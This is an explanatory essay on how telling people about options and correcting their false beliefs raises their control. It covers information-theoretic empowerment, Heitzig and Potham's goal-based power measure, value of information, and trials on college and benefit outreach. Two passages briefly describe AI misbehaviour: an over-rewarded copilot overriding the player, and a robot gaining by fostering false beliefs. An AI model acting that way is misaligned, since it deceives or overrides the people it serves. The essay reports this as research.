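# Informing people to give them more control: new options, corrected beliefs and overload

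## How can learning something give a person more control?

People often miss goals they could reach because they do not know of a way to get there or are wrong about how that way works. Telling them can give them more control over what happens without changing anything else in the world. It can also fail, because every message takes time to read and some messages lead people to make worse choices than before. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have long studied the question. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have joined them more recently, because an assistant that helps mostly by talking has to decide what to tell each person.

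Suppose a tenant's heating fails in January. The law requires the landlord to repair it, and one letter to the city's housing inspectors would get the repair done within a week. But the tenant has never heard of the inspectors, so they buy an electric heater, pay for the power and sleep in a cold bedroom. Learning about the inspectors would be enough for the tenant to get the heating repaired.

*Available control* is what a person could bring about if they knew every option and how each one works. *Effective control* is what they would in fact manage to bring about, for a range of goals, given what they believe and how well they choose. A working boiler is within the tenant's available control but not their effective control. A new law or a gift of money would raise the tenant's available control. Telling the tenant about the inspectors would leave available control unchanged but bring effective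 control closer to it. Effective control cannot exceed available control, because a person who knew everything could do on purpose whatever a mistaken person achieves by accident.

The definition covers a range of goals because people's goals vary and change. This tenant wants heat today, but next month they may want some rent back for the cold weeks, or a way out of the lease. A fact that helps with all of these gives them more control than a fact that helps with one.

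Real leases leave tenants in this position. Furth-Matzkin, in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, compared seventy residential leases from the Greater Boston area with Massachusetts law. The landlords regularly left out the vast majority of tenants' legal rights and remedies, and often included clearly invalid clauses. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, 51 of the 70 leases (73%) had at least one unenforceable clause. The sample is small and local. Another version of the study, *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, uses a survey of 279 tenants to suggest that such clauses may significantly affect what tenants decide and do.

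### Unawareness, false belief and uncertainty

A lease that omits a legal right can leave the tenant *unaware* of it, so that using it never occurs to them. A tenant who doubts that a complaint will work, giving it a 5% chance, has at least considered it and could look up how complaints usually end. An unaware tenant has no estimate to correct and doesn't know to ask, so a helper has to raise the option unprompted. The message can be short, naming the option and giving enough detail to act on, such as the inspectors' address.

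An invalid clause that makes the tenant pay for repairs gives them a *false belief* that they are responsible for the bill. This tenant has already thought of going to the landlord and dropped the idea, so mentioning that option again is useless. The helper has to contradict that specific belief and give the tenant a reason, such as the text of the statute, to trust the helper over a signed document. Questions can also rest on false beliefs. A tenant who asks where to find a cheap boiler engineer is assuming that they have to pay, and a helper who answers only that question leaves the mistake uncorrected.

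*Uncertainty* about which option is best is the more familiar problem. The tenant knows about the inspectors, withholding rent and going to court, but cannot tell which would work. They know what information they lack, so they can ask for it. A comparison of how long each option takes, what it costs and how often it succeeds would help them choose. The best option depends on what the tenant wants, so the helper must either know the tenant's goal or give facts relevant to several possible goals.

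One gap in knowledge often turns into another. A tenant who first hears about the inspectors may then wonder whether complaining gets people evicted, so unawareness has become uncertainty. If the tenant wrongly concludes that it does, the uncertainty becomes a false belief, and the tenant has no more effective control than before the message. Information can also be wasted when it addresses uncertainty but the obstacle is a false belief. For example, a careful comparison of three legal routes does not help someone who wrongly believes that the lease rules out all three.

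Some researchers on AI assistants already treat correcting false beliefs as a way of supporting control. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how far assistants support human agency, includes one on misinformation. Because misinformed users may act against their own goals, the reasoning goes, an assistant that would normally follow instructions closely should push back. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate. Their definition has two further grounds, which concern the person's values. They stress that it covers outcomes rather than capacities, so someone like the tenant can be disempowered with every capacity intact.

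The definition also covers inaccurate beliefs that don't reduce a person's effective control. For example, a tenant who is wrong about when their building was built loses nothing by it in most disputes. Correcting a belief gives a person more control only if a choice they might face depends on that belief.

### Empowerment: control measured in bits

Computer scientists have a standard measure of available control called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted to identify what sugar does for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and concluded that each brings more options. To measure this, they used information theory, the mathematics of sending signals, treating a person's actions as the signal sent and the later state of the world as the signal received. Empowerment is the most information that the actions can carry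 into later states. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The more reliably a person's actions could show up to an observer who sees only the outcomes, the more empowerment the person has.

In symbols, empowerment is the maximum of

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

over all the ways in which the person might choose among the actions A. Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome S before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once the action is known. Now take the simplest case: k options, each of which leads for certain to a different outcome. Knowing the action settles the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the person is equally likely to pick each option, and it then equals log₂ k. One option gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3.

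Options that lead to the same outcome don't add control. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different resulting states. Chance lowers this figure. For example, two buttons that trigger the same coin toss give 0 bits, because nobody could tell from the result which button you pressed.

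Suppose the tenant could end up in any of four situations, which is 2 bits: in the cold flat, in the same flat with the boiler repaired, in the cold flat with a lower rent, or in a new flat. If they know only how to put up with the cold and how to move out, they can steer between two outcomes, which is 1 bit. A message that explains how to get the boiler repaired or the rent lowered can supply the missing bit. But the tenant's empowerment is 2 bits both before and after the message. The formula takes the maximum over every way of acting, including ways that would never occur to this tenant, so their beliefs do not affect the result.

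Klyubin and colleagues came close to this issue when they noted that you may have control "that you do not suspect". For example, a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a certain neuron fire. They dealt with this by including only effects that the agent can perceive. This excludes the neuron but still includes the letter to the inspectors, because the tenant would notice a warm radiator even without knowing how to bring it about.

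The 2005 paper also remarks that knowing the state of one's surroundings can raise empowerment, but it does not develop the idea. If a coin toss decided which of two unlabelled switches works a light and which works a fan, someone who does not know the result has an even chance of getting the light whichever switch they press. Their choice therefore carries 0 bits of information about the outcome. Someone who knows the result can choose between the light and the fan, so their choice can carry 1 bit.

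Empowerment also leaves out whether people get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the course of events can carry the maximum possible information about a person's goals while the person achieves none of them. Its example is an interface that someone has rewired so that every choice gives the wrong result. A person with firm false beliefs about a correctly wired interface is in the same position. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes measuring roughly how many goals people can reach given their information and cognitive abilities, which is closer to effective control.

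Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish potential empowerment, the control an agent could have from a given state, from *effective empowerment*, the influence its actual behavior has on the future. Effective empowerment falls when people leave an option unused, but it differs from effective control in the tenant example because it does not take goals into account.

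### Assistants that open doors

Empowerment appeals to designers of assistants because it lets a machine help someone without first guessing what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal gets it wrong and opens B. A robot that tries to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small to walk through, and D shut because D leads to the same place as C.

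They then tested the idea in a simulation where heavy blocks hemmed in a person on a grid and the assistant could move the blocks. When the person was boxed in at the centre, the empowerment assistant got them to their goal in every trial, while an assistant that tried to infer the goal, treating every square as a possibility, succeeded in 50%. When the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidate goals, one of which was the true one, it also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps against the empowerment assistant's 4.8.

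Twenty people then played a spacecraft-landing game with a software copilot that could not see the landing site. They landed 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus based on a rough proxy for empowerment, and 17% without it. With the bonus, the copilot had learned to steady the craft. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which keeps many options open but doesn't land the craft.

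Myers and colleagues extended the approach to more complex settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), with effective empowerment as the objective. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied a related objective to language models that help programmers. They reasoned that when a programmer types routine code, the next line is easy to predict, so the programmer's keystrokes have little influence on how the program turns out. An assistant should therefore write the routine code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They cut finished programs at random points, picked the longest continuation that was still sufficiently predictable to a language model, and trained the assistant to produce that much. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than the same model without this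 training and with a cap on the length of its suggestions.

None of these assistants is built to change what the person believes. The robot in the door example sends no messages, and Du and colleagues give it no model of what the person knows. Its estimate of the person's empowerment would rise even if a door opened silently behind them. In the 2024 work, the human and the robot have no separate observations, so the modelled human cannot be wrong about the current state. The coding assistant produces text, but it is trained to favour text that the programmer was going to write anyway. Ellis and colleagues say it "completes the obvious and no more". A beginner might learn a trick from it, because text that a language model can easily predict need not be obvious to a beginner, but this would be a by-product. Ellis and colleagues also wanted to avoid interrupting people with clarifying questions,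 so their assistant does not find out what the programmer knows.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) remark in passing that a robot that maximises empowerment as defined in 2005 "would not model human beliefs". They expect a robot built on their own measure to provide useful information, but they offer this as an intuition without deriving it.

Most people would gain more control from being told where an object is than from having a robot hand it to them. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), a man called David looks for an apple in the wrong place. The robot registers his false belief but does not tell him. It waits until the belief stops him, then takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. If the robot had told him where the apples were, he could also have fetched the next one himself or put them somewhere else. Fetching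 is clearly better for someone who cannot reach the shelf, and the tests include wheelchair users and children.

### Why a helper who informs needs theory of mind

How much control a person gains from being told something depends on what they already believe, whereas an open door is open to everyone who can walk through it. Suppose three tenants with the same landlord and the same broken boiler are each told, "You can ask the city to inspect the flat." The first has never heard of inspections and gains an option. The second worked for the housing department for ten years, so they learn nothing new and lose a few seconds. The third has already rejected the idea because they are sure that complaining leads to eviction, and they needed to be told the rules on eviction instead.

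A helper who informs people needs *theory of mind*, which is what psychologists call the ability to work out what another person knows, believes and wants. The effect of a message depends on how the listener's beliefs differ from the truth, and the helper can't observe those beliefs directly. A robot that clears blocks from a corridor can do without most of this ability.

Telling everyone everything and waiting for questions would both save the helper effort, but each fails some people. If everyone is told everything, experts have to read what beginners need, and beginners have to find one useful line among forty, which takes attention and may lead to a worse choice. Waiting for questions works for people who are uncertain, because they know what to ask. It doesn't help the tenant who has never heard of the inspectors, or the one who trusts the invalid clause and so sees nothing to ask about.

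## How can the control gained from a message be calculated?

The standard measure of a message's worth in decision theory is the *value of information*, which is how well a person expects to do by choosing after reading the message, minus how well they expect to do by choosing without it. This applies to one decision with known stakes, while effective control covers a range of goals, so it cannot fully measure control. But it does show when a message makes a difference and what must hold for a message to do no harm.

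### The value of information

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler has time to try only one of two things before a cold spell. They can hire an engineer for $150, who will certainly fix it. Or they can write to the inspectors, which is free but works only if the inspection rules cover the building. A warm flat is worth $500 to the tenant. Hiring the engineer therefore leaves them $350 better off, and writing the letter leaves them either $500 better off or no better off.

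The tenant thinks there is a 60% chance that the rules cover the building. The letter is worth 0.6 × 500 = $300 on average, so they hire the engineer and get $350. Suppose they can first look the building up in a public register. They write the letter and get $500 if it is listed, and otherwise hire the engineer and get $350. Their average is then 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 350 = $440, so checking the register is worth $440 − $350 = $90, all of which comes from the case in which the tenant switches from the engineer to the letter.

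Less reliable sources are worth less. Asking a neighbour who gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth $44, and asking one who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. The letter is a better choice than the engineer only if the tenant thinks the chance of cover is above 70%. A "yes" from the more reliable neighbour raises the tenant's estimate from 60% to about 86%, but a "yes" from the other raises it only to 69%, so the tenant hires the engineer whatever the less reliable neighbour says.

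In the notation of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026), a person with beliefs p who picks the best action a can expect

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(ω) U(a, ω),

where ω runs over the ways the world might be and U is the payoff. The value of information is the average of V over the beliefs that the message might produce, minus V at the person's present beliefs. If someone faces two separate decisions and their payoffs add up, a fact is worth the sum of what it is worth for each.

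The result can't be negative for a perfect reasoner who is free to ignore the message. The tenant could decide to hire the engineer whatever the register shows, and would then get $350, the same as if they hadn't looked. They change that plan only if the register makes another option look better, so their average can't go down. I. J. Good published this argument as a theorem in 1967, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general version in a few lines.

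The theorem needs several assumptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes as far as to call its conclusion "clearly false". London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, review the formal conditions and the work showing that it fails without them. For someone deciding what to tell a tenant, the assumptions come to this:

- Reading is free. If finding the register took an afternoon that the tenant valued at $100, the $90 would not cover it.
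- The tenant can disregard the message. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that a cautious person, who judges each plan by the worst of several probability estimates, can lose from free information if they have to act on it.
- The tenant revises their beliefs correctly, which includes knowing how far to trust the source. If the tenant fully trusted a neighbour who was tossing a coin, they would average $325, which is $25 less than if they had not asked.
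- The tenant picks the best option in the light of their beliefs, makes no slips, and later acts as they planned to.
- The message changes nothing except what the tenant believes. London and Mohseni cite Hirshleifer's work of 1971, which showed that other people's responses to someone's learning something can leave people worse off. A landlord who hears that the tenant has been asking about inspections might refuse to renew the lease.
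- The tenant's choice does not alter the facts in question. Writing the letter does not affect whether the rules cover the building.
- The tenant already has every option in mind.

Even when all of these hold, the theorem is about what the tenant expects by their own estimates, so a true message can still turn out badly. For example, the tenant may learn that the rules cover most buildings on the street, raise their estimate to 80%, write the letter and get nothing because their building is an exception. A helper who knew about the exception could have predicted this.

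The tenant's own estimates are also a poor guide when the tenant is badly mistaken. A tenant who is certain that the rules do not cover the building expects to learn nothing from the register, so they value it at $0 and never open it. A helper who knows that the rules do cover the building can see that the tenant is about to get $350 from the engineer but could get $500 from the letter. Telling the tenant that the rules apply is therefore worth $150, provided they believe it.

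An unaware tenant cannot do the calculation, because the letter is not on their list of options. London and Mohseni describe how a person can add a catch-all option that stands for everything they haven't thought of, and treat discovering a new option as looking more closely at the catch-all. They prove that, under broad conditions, looking more closely at one's options before acting has positive expected value. A person can therefore have good reason to ask whether they have missed anything, even with no idea what it might be.

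### Four buttons

The tenant's calculation required a dollar figure for a warm flat. A helper who does not know what a person wants has no such figure, so some designers turned to empowerment instead. But empowerment does not change when a person's beliefs change, as a small numerical example shows.

A panel has four buttons, which turn on the heating, the light, the radio and the fan. A person presses one of them. The four actions lead to four different outcomes, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

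Suppose the person wrongly believes that the radio and fan buttons don't work, and so never presses them. Or suppose somebody has swapped the labels on those two buttons, so the person gets the fan when they want the radio. In both cases their empowerment is still 2 bits, because neither mistake changes the wiring.

*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on how accurate its picture of the world is. Only one of the two mistakes changes the estimate. A person who thinks that two buttons are dead expects three outcomes (heating, light or nothing) and calculates log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A person with swapped labels expects the correct number of outcomes, four, and calculates 2 bits, so they have no sign that anything is wrong.

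Another version averages empowerment over the situations that a person can tell apart. Its value changes with some messages, such as one that tells the person which of two unlabelled switches works the light. But the formula still assumes that the person makes the best use of what they know, so it cannot represent someone who is sure of the wrong answer.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that outcomes carry as much information about the person's goal with their rewired interface as with a working one. So no measure that stays the same when goals are swapped can guarantee that the person has any chance of success.

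A helper that maximised empowerment could therefore choose badly. In another of their examples, a person has four possible goals, and a robot can let the person either flip seven switches that have no bearing on any goal or pursue the goals. Over three steps, the switches give 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal. Pursuing the goals gives about 3.7 bits, and the person can reach every one with certainty.

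### Counting the goals a person would reach

The measure that Heitzig and Potham published in 2025 and revised in 2026 starts from goals. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the chance that they would attain it if they tried, given how they actually behave, mistakes included. The person's power is then

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same figure as for empowerment.

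Suppose the possible goals are the four outcomes on the panel, with no discount for delay. A person who believes that the radio and fan buttons don't work can get the heating or the light whenever they want it, but never gets the radio or the fan. The four values of C are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2, so the person has 1 bit of power. After they are told that all the buttons work, the sum is 4 and they have 2 bits, so the message adds 1 bit.

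| The person's situation | Empowerment (bits) | C for heating, light, radio, fan | Power with ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all four buttons | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Believes two are dead | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Has two labels swapped | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Has two labels missing, and guesses | 2 | 1, 1, ½, ½ | 1.32 |

The person in the last row knows that they don't know which button is the radio. They get it half the time, so a message adds less to their control (0.68 bits) than to that of someone with a firm false belief. The figure of 1 bit for the dead buttons depends on the person never trying them. If they pressed one anyway when they wanted the radio or the fan, because they had nothing to lose, they too would have 1.32 bits.

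Bits measure ratios, so each new option adds less than the one before. Telling the person about one of the two working buttons takes them from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, and telling them about the other adds 0.42 bits. For someone who already has eight reliable options, a ninth adds 0.17 bits. By this measure, a helper with time for one message usually does the most good by giving it to the person with the fewest options.

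The measure can also account for the time a message takes. Each step of delay multiplies every C by a discount factor γ, which lowers power by ζ log₂(1/γ). With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the values in Heitzig and Potham's simulation, each step lowers power by about 0.03 bits. Hearing that the two buttons work would then still increase power overall if it took up to 34 steps. The discount depends only on time, so a tiring message is discounted no more than an easy one of the same length.

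### Why zeta is above 1

One person can choose between two certain outcomes, and so has two goals with C = 1. Another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two different goals, and so has four goals with C = ½. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 2 and both people would have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, each ½ becomes ¼, so the second person's sum falls to 1 and they have 0 bits, while the first person still has 1 bit. Raising C to a power above 1 shrinks small chances proportionally more than large ones, so a few reliable options can outweigh many unreliable ones.

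In the revised version, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of axioms. Under one axiom, moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so ζ must be greater than 1. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up when a person plays two unconnected games at once.

The axioms leave ζ open but give a reason for choosing 2. A person who can choose among k possible outcomes has log₂ k bits of control, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0. If the outcome is purely random, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, as far below zero as full control is above it. A negative value then means that the outcome depends more on chance than on what the person does.

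### How many options should a helper mention?

If someone picks only from the options they know of, telling them about another option has the same effect on Heitzig and Potham's measure as adding a new one to the world. They calculate how many options a robot should make available to a person. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, but under their measure the number is limited because the person makes errors.

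They model the person as *Boltzmann-rational*: someone who picks better options more often but makes random errors, with one number, β (beta), setting how rare the errors are. Such a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β times the option's value. Suppose there are k options and each leads to a different goal. The option the person wants has value 1 and the others have value 0, so the person hits the right one with probability

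C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

With β = 2 and two options they succeed 88% of the time. With 24 options they succeed 24% of the time, because there are now 23 wrong options to land on. All k goals have the same C, so

power = log₂ (k × C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂ (e^β + k − 1).

The term log₂ k grows as the menu gets longer, and the last term subtracts more and more for errors. The peak comes where the two balance. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and solving for k gives

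k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If ζ were 1, every extra option would add a little power, so there would be no peak. With ζ = 2, power peaks at about 6 options when β = 2 and at about 19 when β = 3.

| Options | Chance of hitting the intended one, β = 2 | Power, β = 2 (bits) | Power, β = 3 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| 19 | 29% | 0.69 | 2.40 |
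| 24 | 24% | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| 41 | 16% | about 0 | 2.20 |

Someone with β = 2 who knows of two options has 0.63 bits of power. Telling them about four more raises it to 1.09 bits, but telling them about 22 more instead lowers it to 0.50. With 41 options, they have no more power than with one. These results don't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes a person who makes no slips and can ignore what they don't need, while in this model every option on the list is another chance to make a mistake.

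The table also suggests a helper can do more by making a list easier to use than by cutting it. For the person facing 24 options, cutting the list to six raises power from 0.50 bits to 1.09. If clear labels and a sensible order raised their β from 2 to 3, they could keep all 24 options and have 2.38 bits. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, and note that this would give a robot a reason to seek situations where people choose well.

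Even with the best menu, which has six options when β = 2, the person gets something other than what they wanted 40% of the time. That may be fine for choosing a film, but not for choosing a legal remedy with a deadline. A larger ζ makes the measure stricter. With ζ = 3, the measure peaks at about three options, and the person chooses what they wanted 79% of the time.

### How far to trust the numbers

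The menu sizes above depend on assumed values of β, and they are very sensitive to those values because β is in an exponent. If a helper assumes someone's β is 3 when it is really 2, and offers 19 options, the person gets 0.69 bits, when six options would have given them 1.09. Heitzig and Potham say that a robot might estimate β from observations, but their result on menus takes β as given.

In the model, errors are also random, and every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Real mistakes tend to follow a pattern. For example, people confuse options with similar names or choose the first one listed. They can also skim, search or stop after the first few options, which the modelled person cannot do. The peak at six options is therefore a prediction of the model that only experiments with real menus can test.

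Every goal counts equally too. Telling someone who has one reliable option about a second is worth 1 bit, whether the new option is a repaired boiler or a different ringtone. The total also depends on how finely the goals are divided, since painting a wall can count as one goal, or as eight if each of eight possible colours is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest that a robot could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them. But it would then have to guess what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

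There is also no proof that an assistant built to maximise this measure would inform people well. The nearest result concerns what a robot reveals about itself. In an example from the 2025 version, a robot can do either of two tasks, and a person has two buttons for requesting them. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess, so each C is ½ and, with ζ = 2, the person has −1 bit. If the robot ignores the buttons and does one of the tasks, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a careful person has 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to label them.

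Heitzig and Potham also prove more generally that a robot that fully maximises the measure, when dealing with a single, perfectly rational person, does at least as well if it commits at the start to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway. But a binding promise also restricts what the robot can do later, whereas a message about the inspectors or a dead button changes only what the person believes. For such messages, Heitzig and Potham offer only an intuition that the robot would provide useful information, and in one of their examples it gains by fostering false beliefs.

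## Does telling people about options they did not know of help them?

People who learn about a scholarship or benefit still have to believe the news, fill in forms and often wait for an official to approve them. Economists have tested how much such information helps by sending it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with people who did not receive it. In some trials the information made no difference, while in others it roughly doubled the number of people who took the opportunity. The effect depended a lot on what had been stopping people from taking it.

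### Students who lacked good advice

The vast majority of top-scoring American students from poor families apply to no selective college, even though those colleges would usually charge them less than the ones they attend. Hoxby and Turner (2013), in *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, considered whether these students were well informed about selective colleges but preferred to stay near home, or did not know what the colleges would really cost them and how to get in. Many were among the few high scorers in their school, so counsellors and college recruiters were unlikely to have given them this information.

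Hoxby and Turner randomly assigned 18,000 students in their last year of school to six groups of 3,000. Two-thirds of the students were top scorers from low-income families at schools with few others like them. One group got nothing, one got a full packet that cost about $6 per student, and the other four got parts of the packet. The full packet contained advice on choosing and applying to colleges, graduation rates for nearby colleges, examples of what poorer families actually pay, and application fee waivers that required no paperwork. It did not recommend any particular college.

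The low-income students who were sent the full packet made 19% more applications than those who were sent nothing. They were 31% more likely to get into a college where most students had scores like theirs and 19% (about 5 percentage points) more likely to enrol in one.

Hoxby and Turner put most weight on enrolment, because free applications might lead anyone to apply to more colleges. If students had been right on average about their chances and costs, the colleges' replies would have confirmed what they expected, and they would have enrolled at much the same colleges as before. The packet also generally did less for students from richer families or from schools with many high scorers, who were more likely to have heard the advice already. According to EdTrust's *Bridging the College Info Gap*, students who got the mailings also knew more about which colleges matched their qualifications.

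Application advice without the waivers changed enrolment almost as much as the full packet did. The waivers alone mostly increased applications.

How much each fact helped also depended on what else students could find out. In earlier years, a packet about costs had affected enrolment about twice as much as one about applying. After a law required every college to put a cost calculator on its website by October 2011, the packet about costs had a smaller effect than the one about applying. Other changes between those years may have contributed, but this is what we would expect if information helps people less when they can easily find it elsewhere.

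Many students never saw the material. In a phone survey, only 40% of students who had been sent fee waivers remembered them, and only 28% remembered the other packets. Families had often mistaken the material for advertisements from companies that sell college advice and thrown it away. Hoxby and Turner estimated that the full packet made students who remembered it 46% more likely to enrol in a college that matched their scores. They expected a well-known organisation, such as the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, to get results closer to this higher figure.

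### The same idea on a national scale

The College Board then ran its own version. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) covers about 785,000 low- and middle-income students with scores in the top half. Most got only emails, while others got brochures, some with extras such as fee waivers or text reminders. The material included or linked to a personal list of 12 colleges, which an algorithm chose using the student's scores and the records of similar students from the same county.

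The estimated effect on attendance at four-year colleges was 0.0 percentage points, and the sample was large enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.4 points. In the second year of the trial, when the researchers could check, seeing the list did not make students more likely to attend a college on it.

About a third of the students with an online list opened it. Students who could send their scores to more colleges for free sent about 9% more scores. But they sent them to both more selective and less selective colleges, and they enrolled in the same kinds of college as everyone else.

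Gurantz and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differed from those of the earlier trial. They wrote to a much broader group, often by email, and the College Board did not want to promote particular colleges. Students may also have been wary of an organisation that usually charges them for tests, the opposite of what Hoxby and Turner had predicted. By 2016 selective colleges were doing more to reach poorer students, partly because of the earlier research, so the students who got no message may also have known more.

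The two trials conflict less when one compares similar students. For low-income high scorers at schools with few others, the College Board's material raised the average SAT score at the college attended by 2.7 points (standard error 2.7), while Hoxby and Turner's earlier packet raised it by 15.5 points (standard error 7.1). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, and a true effect of around 5 points would fit both results. Hoxby and Turner's estimate may therefore be too high for these students, but the College Board's result does not rule out a benefit for them. The College Board's result for the wider group is hard to dispute.

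### Students who doubted the price

Nearly everyone who grows up in Michigan has heard of the University of Michigan. Its poorest in-state students pay an average of about $3,200 a year after grants, compared with about $12,300 at nearby Eastern Michigan University. Yet few high-achieving students from poor families applied. In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) suspected that these students were put off by not knowing what they would pay until after they applied.

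They worked with the university to send 1,932 such students a large, brightly coloured packet promising four years of free tuition to anyone the university admitted. The offer, called the HAIL Scholarship, required no financial-aid forms. Another 1,978 students, at other schools, got the university's usual brochures. Of those who got the offer, 68% applied and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% of the others. Yet the students who enrolled received almost the same grants in both groups, about $24,000 in the first year. Most would have qualified for free tuition without the offer.

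Students learned from the offer that they could afford to go, but it also gave them a little more available control. Previously, even a perfectly informed student could not have fixed the price of four years at the university before applying.

Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Certainty*, tried to separate the two. They divided 1,796 students into three groups by school. One group got the HAIL promise. Another got a nearly identical packet, but one paragraph of its letter instead described the university's existing free-tuition programme. That programme is for families with incomes up to $65,000 and assets up to $50,000, and their finances are checked after the student applies. The third group got the usual material, and 35% of them applied. The letter about the existing programme raised applications by 8 percentage points but had no detectable effect on enrolment.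 The promise raised applications by 28 points, to 63%, and enrolment from 17% to 26%.

This is good evidence that promising a scholarship works better than describing one, but weaker evidence that information is useless. The university was already advertising the existing programme on billboards and television, so many students in the third group may have known about it. The descriptive letter also left students to work out whether their family qualified, while the HAIL letter guaranteed them the scholarship if they were admitted. Because the promise came early, covered four years and removed the check on family finances, we cannot tell from the trial which of these features mattered most.

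The promise itself raised enrolment by 9 points, compared with 15 before. Dynarski told The Hechinger Report that poorer families had become more aware of financial aid, so more students were applying without the offer.

### People who were stopped by forms

Paperwork can stop people from claiming a benefit even when they have heard of it and believe they can get it. American students have to complete the FAFSA, a long form about their family's finances, to get government aid for college. In *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) offered help with the form to families who were having their taxes prepared. The trial covered 26,162 people in 156 tax offices in Ohio and North Carolina, according to the research centre J-PAL.

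Some families got help with the financial aid form and an estimate of the aid they could expect. Among final-year school students whose parents got this help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of those whose parents did not. Families who got the information without the help did no better than families who got neither. In a 2009 version of the study, Bettinger and colleagues report that information alone had no significant effect even on whether people sent in the form.

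Information did more for older people who were missing out on food assistance. In *Take-up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied 30,000 people who probably qualified for the US programme SNAP but were not enrolled. Over the next nine months, 6% of those who were told nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were told they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help applying. One possible reason information did more here than in the student-aid trial is that more of these people had not realised they qualified.

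| Trial and outcome | No new message | Information only | With help or a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettinger and colleagues: completed two years of college | 28% | No improvement | 36% |
| Finkelstein and Notowidigdo: enrolled in food assistance | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Burland and colleagues: applied to the university | 35% | 43% | 63% |
| Burland and colleagues: enrolled at the university | 17% | No detectable change | 26% |

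The people who signed up for food assistance because of either message, even the one offering help, were less sick and received lower benefits than those who signed up without a message. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo take this as a sign that needier people face greater obstacles to making good choices. A helper who judged the messages only by how many people enrolled would miss this difference.

Helping people usually costs more than sending them a letter, but the difference varies. The families in the tax offices were already sitting with someone who knew their finances, so helping them with the form added little cost. Hoxby and Turner compare their $6 packet with a trial in which ten hours with an expert college counsellor cost about $600 per student. That trial found no significant effect on most outcomes, partly because it was small. Gurantz and colleagues reviewed later work and concluded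 that one-to-one counselling consistently improves applications and attendance.

### Messages about a person's own case

Older Americans who buy drug insurance through Medicare, the public health-insurance programme, can choose among many private plans. Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison Friction*, sent some of them a letter comparing what the plans would cost them personally, which they could already have looked up for free. The trial was small, with 451 people according to J-PAL's *Cutting Through the Clutter*. Of those who got the letter, 28% changed plan, compared with 17% of the others in the trial. The letter lowered predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year, or 5%.

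That average covers everyone who got the letter, including the large majority who kept their plan. If only the extra 11% who switched had saved money, they would have had to save about $900 each, out of costs of roughly $2,000. More likely, the letter also led people who would have switched anyway to choose cheaper plans.

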